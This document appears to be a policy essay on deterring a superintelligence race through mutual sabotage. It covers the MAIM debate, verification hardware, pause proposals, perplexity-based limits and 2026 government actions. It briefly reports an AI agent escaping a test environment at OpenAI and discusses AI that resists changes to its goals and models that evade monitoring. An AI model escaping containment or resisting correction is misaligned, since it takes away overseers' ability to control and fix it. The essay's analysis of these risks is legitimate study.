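Companies approach full automation of AI research in small steps, so it is a less clear line than it sounds. No single step seems worth a war, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Even the companies, which can see all their own data, define such lines differently.

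The line may also come too late. David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, that a company could go very quickly from acceptable uses of AI, such as programming, to a decisive advantage. An earlier line, at the ability to automate research, would also cover ordinary products, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too.

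Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the US power grid. But a rival has no everyday reason to attack power stations, so it can easily stay far from that line, whereas an AI company moves towards full automation just by competing for customers.

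### Timely detection

Abecassis worries that an intelligence explosion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, and they consider that plenty of time to intervene. Months could still be tight, since even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to reach a firmer conclusion from outside and then persuade its government to act on it.

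Better algorithms are hard to detect from outside, so governments would have to spy on their rivals. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns that this spying could raise tensions, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help the spying country catch up.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, is the best-known critique of MAIM, and uncertainty about a rival's progress is central to it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the argument that nobody could be sure when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

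Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, a government that was unsure whether it was under attack could wait, because it would still be able to retaliate. Under MAIM, a rival with superintelligence could probably block sabotage, so a government that waits may lose its only chance to act. Doubt therefore gives it a reason to attack. Arnold describes how this could escalate, with each side striking early because it expects the other to.

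Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't show that open threats would reduce it. Their argument that threats would help depends on talks and inspections. Abecassis finds this argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat. A government could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

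### Lasting damage

Sabotage might only slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to a copy made before the interference. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in war games about superintelligence in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. Abecassis has not yet seen even missile strikes stop AI development in a game, though the games are a small sample of invented scenarios.

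Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Some of the targets might also be outside the homeland, since Chinese companies rent computing power abroad that an attack on China's own data centres wouldn't affect. The United States could cut off some of that supply through its export rules, without an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is still highly concentrated, and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money. This is a good argument while a project still needs its largest data centres, but it gets weaker as the software improves. Once software is 100 times as efficient, a company that has lost 99% of its chips can still run as much AI as it previously could with all of them. An attack late in a software-only explosion might therefore achieve very little, and the attacker couldn't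 destroy the algorithms if copies existed elsewhere.

A delay could still matter between close rivals. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-month delay from sabotage erases its lead. A nine-month delay puts the saboteur ahead, and the former leader then has the same reason to attack. Stealing the leader's model would also narrow the gap, so one defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as a form of sabotage.

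### A believable threat

Sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival's AI puts far more at risk than retaliating after a nuclear attack, when a government has little left to lose. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. American leaders might also dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

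The usual answer to this problem is a ladder of responses, in which a government could begin with minor, deniable interference and show its resolve step by step. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Although anonymous sabotage can still do damage, a company whose training run fails for unknown reasons doesn't learn that a foreign government wants it to stop, or what would satisfy that government.

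Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole argument, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence
- a 60% chance that China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down.

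Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The same numbers give about a 17% chance that China attacks successfully and the United States doesn't back down. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a stable standoff and a serious conflict would begin with the same two steps.

### A reward for restraint

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as it would if rivals sabotaged it, so it may as well pursue the project.

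Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and an attempt to build it costs 10. If holding back is worth nothing, trying makes sense unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of succeeding. If holding back is worth 20, for example because the rival also stops, a 70% chance is enough to deter the attempt. But if superintelligence is worth 1,000, the chance needed rises to 99% when holding back is worth nothing and 97% when it is worth 20. Deterrence is therefore hardest if governments believe that superintelligence brings world domination, the same belief that would lead them to threaten sabotage.

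Risk-averse leaders might hold back at lower odds. Otherwise, Abecassis argues, the saboteur would have to threaten much more than the AI project, which would make a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede the point. They reply that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state, because the threat of sabotage could steer that state away from the most dangerous methods, such as full recursive self-improvement, and make it spend money on protection. This is more modest than the original claim that no state would dare to attempt a monopoly, and it is easier to defend.

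A threat also needs a promise that the sabotage will end if the rival stops. If China sabotaged American AI while expanding its own, Delaney expects the United States to escalate. A joint slowdown would be much easier to accept, but each side would need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

### Fortify, hurry or negotiate

A government that takes the threat seriously may decide to protect its AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want projects to stay visible and vulnerable instead, so that no state can rush to build superintelligence in secret. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States fortifies its data centres, conceals its progress and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

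RAND researchers have proposed less aggressive versions of self-protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance would justify an attack. But this plan calls on the United States to hide and disperse its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's, so the two countries can't both fully succeed with it.

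Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defences are expensive and may not protect a data centre against a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones or against the loss of its power supply.

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's heavy fortification of its AI projects as a sign of hostile intentions. But companies also need protection from criminals and terrorists, so the other side couldn't easily tell defence from preparation to race ahead. Leaving AI projects easy to penetrate would also conflict with the other aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

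The threat of sabotage could also make a state hurry. If superintelligence would let the state block an attack, the state has a reason to keep the last stage of development short and secret.

Hendrycks and Khoja think fear of sabotage would lead rivals to negotiate instead. They argue that neither side would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and that sabotage provides one. Abecassis suggests enforcing limits at an earlier stage, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, because outsiders can see factories and large buildings. Such limits would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and by late 2026 they might already be too late to prevent a software-only explosion.

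### How governments saw such attacks in 2026

Data centres have already become military targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. Brookings reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that fire suppression systems caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

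Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its attack shows that a government will strike commercial data centres during a war, but is little evidence of whether China or the United States would strike the other's in peacetime. It has also given everyone another reason to fortify their data centres. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest AI sites to become high-value targets, and Defense.info describes an American push to harden computing capacity.

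In August, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, brought preventive strikes into mainstream policy debate. His report for the Center for a New American Security, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), says the US government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China is about to reach AGI first. According to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, Stokes calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja had dismissed AGI, the trigger Stokes chose, as too vague a threshold to deter anyone.

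The Chinese outlet Kankan News (2026) said the proposal exposed America's "black hand". The OECD's AI incident monitor listed it as a hazard and recorded that no attack had taken place. Neither the proposal nor the reaction to it was government policy. Mazarr sees no sign yet that either government thinks the way MAIM assumes. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr adds that this could change if one side suddenly faced possible strategic defeat.

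## Which arrangements could keep the approach stable?

A government that fears defeat by a rival's AI has less reason to attack if it believes the rival won't gain a decisive advantage, or won't use one. A promise does little to create that belief, because a growing power can break its word once it is strong. An arrangement therefore has to reduce the reason to race or strike and let each side check that the other is complying. Most proposals are better at reducing the reason to race or strike than at making compliance checkable.

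### Promising not to use a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do on its own to convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to.

The easiest step is for the United States to pledge publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty. Breaking the pledge would damage America's reputation, but if an aggressive government valued domination at 1,000 and the lost reputation at 100, it would make the pledge, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it.

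Spending money to show good faith doesn't reassure rivals. Such spending is convincing when only a sincere government would pay for it, but an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while its AI develops, so it would pay too. Rivals also have to worry that future presidents might have different intentions, or that power might change the current president's.

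Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements that would make the United States lose something valuable if it broke its word. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This would reduce the gain from aggression, and a rival could count the chips. However, a country with very powerful AI might soon be so rich that losing them would matter little, or it might take them back by force.

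The United States could also train its AI systems to refuse to help overpower other countries. Rivals would then have to verify that the systems they know about would refuse and that there are no others. Both are difficult, since anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply. With recursive self-improvement, a system that refuses to attack might still help build a successor that would attack. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to build a successor without the same restriction. But AI that resists changes to its goals is harder to correct if those goals turn out to be wrong.

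More ordinary steps include giving Congress a greater say over first strikes, though the details would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick attack by automated weapons.

None of these steps would fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American superiority and American hostility, but most governments are less certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 300 by attacking now and 1,000 if the United States later overpowered it. Attacking makes sense only if the rival thinks the chance of being overpowered is above 30%. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of using that advantage is below 30%. If the rival thinks the United States has only a 40% chance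 of gaining the advantage, it will hold back unless it thinks the United States is more than 75% likely to use it. The reassurance also has to last only until the rival catches up.

American actions in 2026 have probably made reassurance harder. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations described reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. The US government had also just ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models.

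### Chips that prove how they are used

A rival wouldn't have to trust a government's word if AI chips could provide proof of how they had been used. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitored it. The processor could confirm, for example, that the chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size, without revealing the model. It could also block forbidden work, and it would disable the device if anyone tried to open the enclosure.

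The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design. They could design the system together and justify every choice, or each could make its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both and shut down if they disagreed. Inspectors from each bloc could watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices.

If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and an over 99% chance if the batch had 5,000. Large-scale cheating would therefore be risky. But a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model, and inspectors would almost certainly miss it.

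Aarne and Petrie list several agreements that could preserve a balance of power. Some would need the new hardware and some would not.

| Agreement | Could a rival check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of training runs | Yes, with the new hardware | Algorithms keep improving |
| Limit total data-centre compute | Yes, by tracking chips | Algorithms keep improving, though more slowly |
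| Limit what models can do | Only with tests that developers can't fool | The side with more chips can run more copies |
| Share the leading models | Partly, because each side knows what it has received | The leader may keep a better model secret |
| Let each bloc switch off the other's chips | Yes, because each bloc controls its own switch | A bloc could use the switch for blackmail |
| Do all frontier research in one joint project | Only by ruling out secret projects elsewhere | The leader gives up its lead |

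The leader would prefer to give up less, so it could offer a sovereignty guarantee, under which it would keep its lead but promise not to develop anything that threatened other countries' nuclear deterrents. A weaker country has good reason to refuse, because it might be too far behind to object by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. Aarne and Petrie expect such a country to demand a balance of power while it still has some leverage.

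Hardware could help with the commitment problem. If chips accepted new rules only with the approval of all the main participants, a government that became stronger couldn't immediately abandon the agreement. It could build chips without the restrictions, but this would take time and rivals might notice. However, one country could find a flaw that released its own chips from the rules and then veto the repair, leaving it the only country free to race.

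Much of this technology doesn't exist yet. Security processors and tamper-resistant cases are already on sale, but commercial versions probably couldn't withstand a determined government. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the full technology might take several years to develop. The world would also have to register or retire its large stock of ordinary AI chips, on which a software-only intelligence explosion could already run.

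### Making an attack less useful

Mazarr would start with steps that need no new technology. Under Mazarr's strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", rivals would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The strategy also includes better intelligence about rivals, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a large effort to protect society from AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

The most important part of Mazarr's proposal is that countries stay able to retaliate after an attack, as in the Cold War, whatever AI their rivals have. This would include stronger computer security, backup systems, better disaster recovery, and data centres that could survive an attack. The United States and China could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

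This approach gives countries less reason to strike, even without verification, because a country that has protected its power grid and nuclear forces has less to fear from a rival's breakthrough. Those protections are also useful if the breakthrough never comes. But the approach does little to slow the race, since Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing, and China would presumably do the same. It would also take years, so it depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, as Mazarr expects.

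### An option to slow down

Restraint and resilience would make a sudden shift in power less dangerous. Slowing AI development would make the shift itself less sudden.

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and safety research could keep up. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would need to agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it, and who would decide.

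Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic points out that training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos. It adds that anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Inspection systems for nuclear missiles took decades to build, and AI developers may not have that long. One company could pause immediately on its own, but this would mostly change which company leads.

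Staff at the leading companies made a similar request on 28 July in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it by the following day, while The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories in November. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

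According to The Decoder, the statement argues that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. So many senior people signed it that it is hard to dismiss this as the view of a few worried researchers. However, the signatories disagreed about much else. The statement also didn't ask for a pause, and its call for ways to slow development doesn't commit anyone to using them.

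OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies define the limits by agreeing on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each one, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

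*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They backed Pachocki's suggestion to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

A language model reads text one word fragment at a time and gives every possible next fragment a probability. If it always gave the correct fragment a 50% chance, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. At 25%, its perplexity would be 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69, and lower is better.

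OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. The typical probability a model gave to the correct fragment of code therefore rose from 37% to 47%. That seems a small change for such a large gain in ability, so a limit based on this loss would have to be very precise.

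Perplexity has one big advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. It falls when a company finds a better pretraining method, as well as when it buys more chips. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it much better than compute alone for this reason.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

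First, loss measures only pretraining, so it misses everything a model learns later through reinforcement learning on graded tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
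| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

The second drawback is that a company could change its score by adjusting its training or the format of the test. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

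The test losses of different companies' models aren't comparable either, because each company uses its own code for the test. Outsiders can compare only how quickly the losses fall. A rival government couldn't check even that without access to the code and the model.

A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (range 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. METR's time horizons would then double about every seven months again, instead of every 3.6. But companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the real effect could be smaller.

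Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and wants outside evaluators to check the results. Combining measures is more sensible than relying on perplexity, but it would give companies more to argue about, and some of the measures, especially the speed-up from AI, are much harder to estimate than loss.

### The case against slowing down

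The strongest practical objection to a slowdown is that a more careful developer could lose its lead to a less careful one. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public closed models. If the leading American companies had stopped for six months while Chinese companies kept up their pace, the Chinese companies could have ended up three months ahead. They might have slowed down once they had nobody to copy, but no government would want to rely on that. Anthropic accepts that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

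A short pause by one company is possible. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that this had a "real competitive cost". A company can't sustain such a pause for long if its rivals carry on.

A joint pause avoids the problem but creates another, because the leader stays ahead and followers give up their chance to overtake it. Followers may therefore suspect the leader's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before its June proposal. In Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accuses the company of promoting an option that it doesn't plan to take. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, complained that Anthropic warned of disaster and then raced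 ahead. Such suspicions matter even if they are unfair, because a government that sees a pause as a business tactic is unlikely to join it.

If the stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year during a two-year pause, developers would have about eleven times as many chips when it ended and could quickly make up much of the lost progress. To avoid this, a pause would have to cover chip production or end gradually. A pause would also delay the medical and scientific benefits of better AI.

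These are good arguments against a long pause by one company or country, but they are weaker against building the means to verify a pause, which would let governments decide later whether to pause.

### What governments have done

The US government has started with US companies. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

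The accord could make accidents less likely, and it may train auditors whom a later international agreement could use. But it sets no limit on the pace of research and gives China nothing to check, so it does little to reduce either country's reason to race or strike.

The United States and China have also made a narrow commitment to each other. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment addresses one way a war could start by accident, but it doesn't restrict AI research, and neither country is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

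OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, The Decoder reports. Its powers would depend on what its inspectors could measure.

### Why software is harder to limit than compute

Inspectors can count chips, because few factories make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. An agreement could require every factory to report its output, and inspectors could then compare those reports with the chips in registered data centres. They would miss small numbers of chips, but a hidden project large enough to matter would leave a noticeable gap between the two counts.

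To prove that it has stopped looking for better algorithms, a company would have to let inspectors see most of its research, including the methods it least wants rivals to learn. Even then, the inspectors would have to decide which experiments counted as looking for better algorithms, which would be difficult because the same experiment might make a model cheaper, safer and more capable.

Chips with guarantee processors would help only partly. They could measure how many calculations a training run used, but detecting whether a program contained an important new idea would be much harder. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country could obey a limit on training runs and use its remaining compute to run automated researchers, which would find ways to train better models within the limit. A limit on total compute would slow this research without stopping it.

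Laws that apply only above a threshold of training compute, such as California's, have a related weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that many governments planned their AI laws on the assumption that capability comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer.

Governments could keep lowering a compute limit to make up for better software, but they would have to agree on how fast. If the limit starts at 10^26 calculations per training run and software efficiency triples every year, the limit has to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to hold capability steady. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, it has to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24. The companies with the best evidence about the true rate have commercial reasons to keep that evidence secret.
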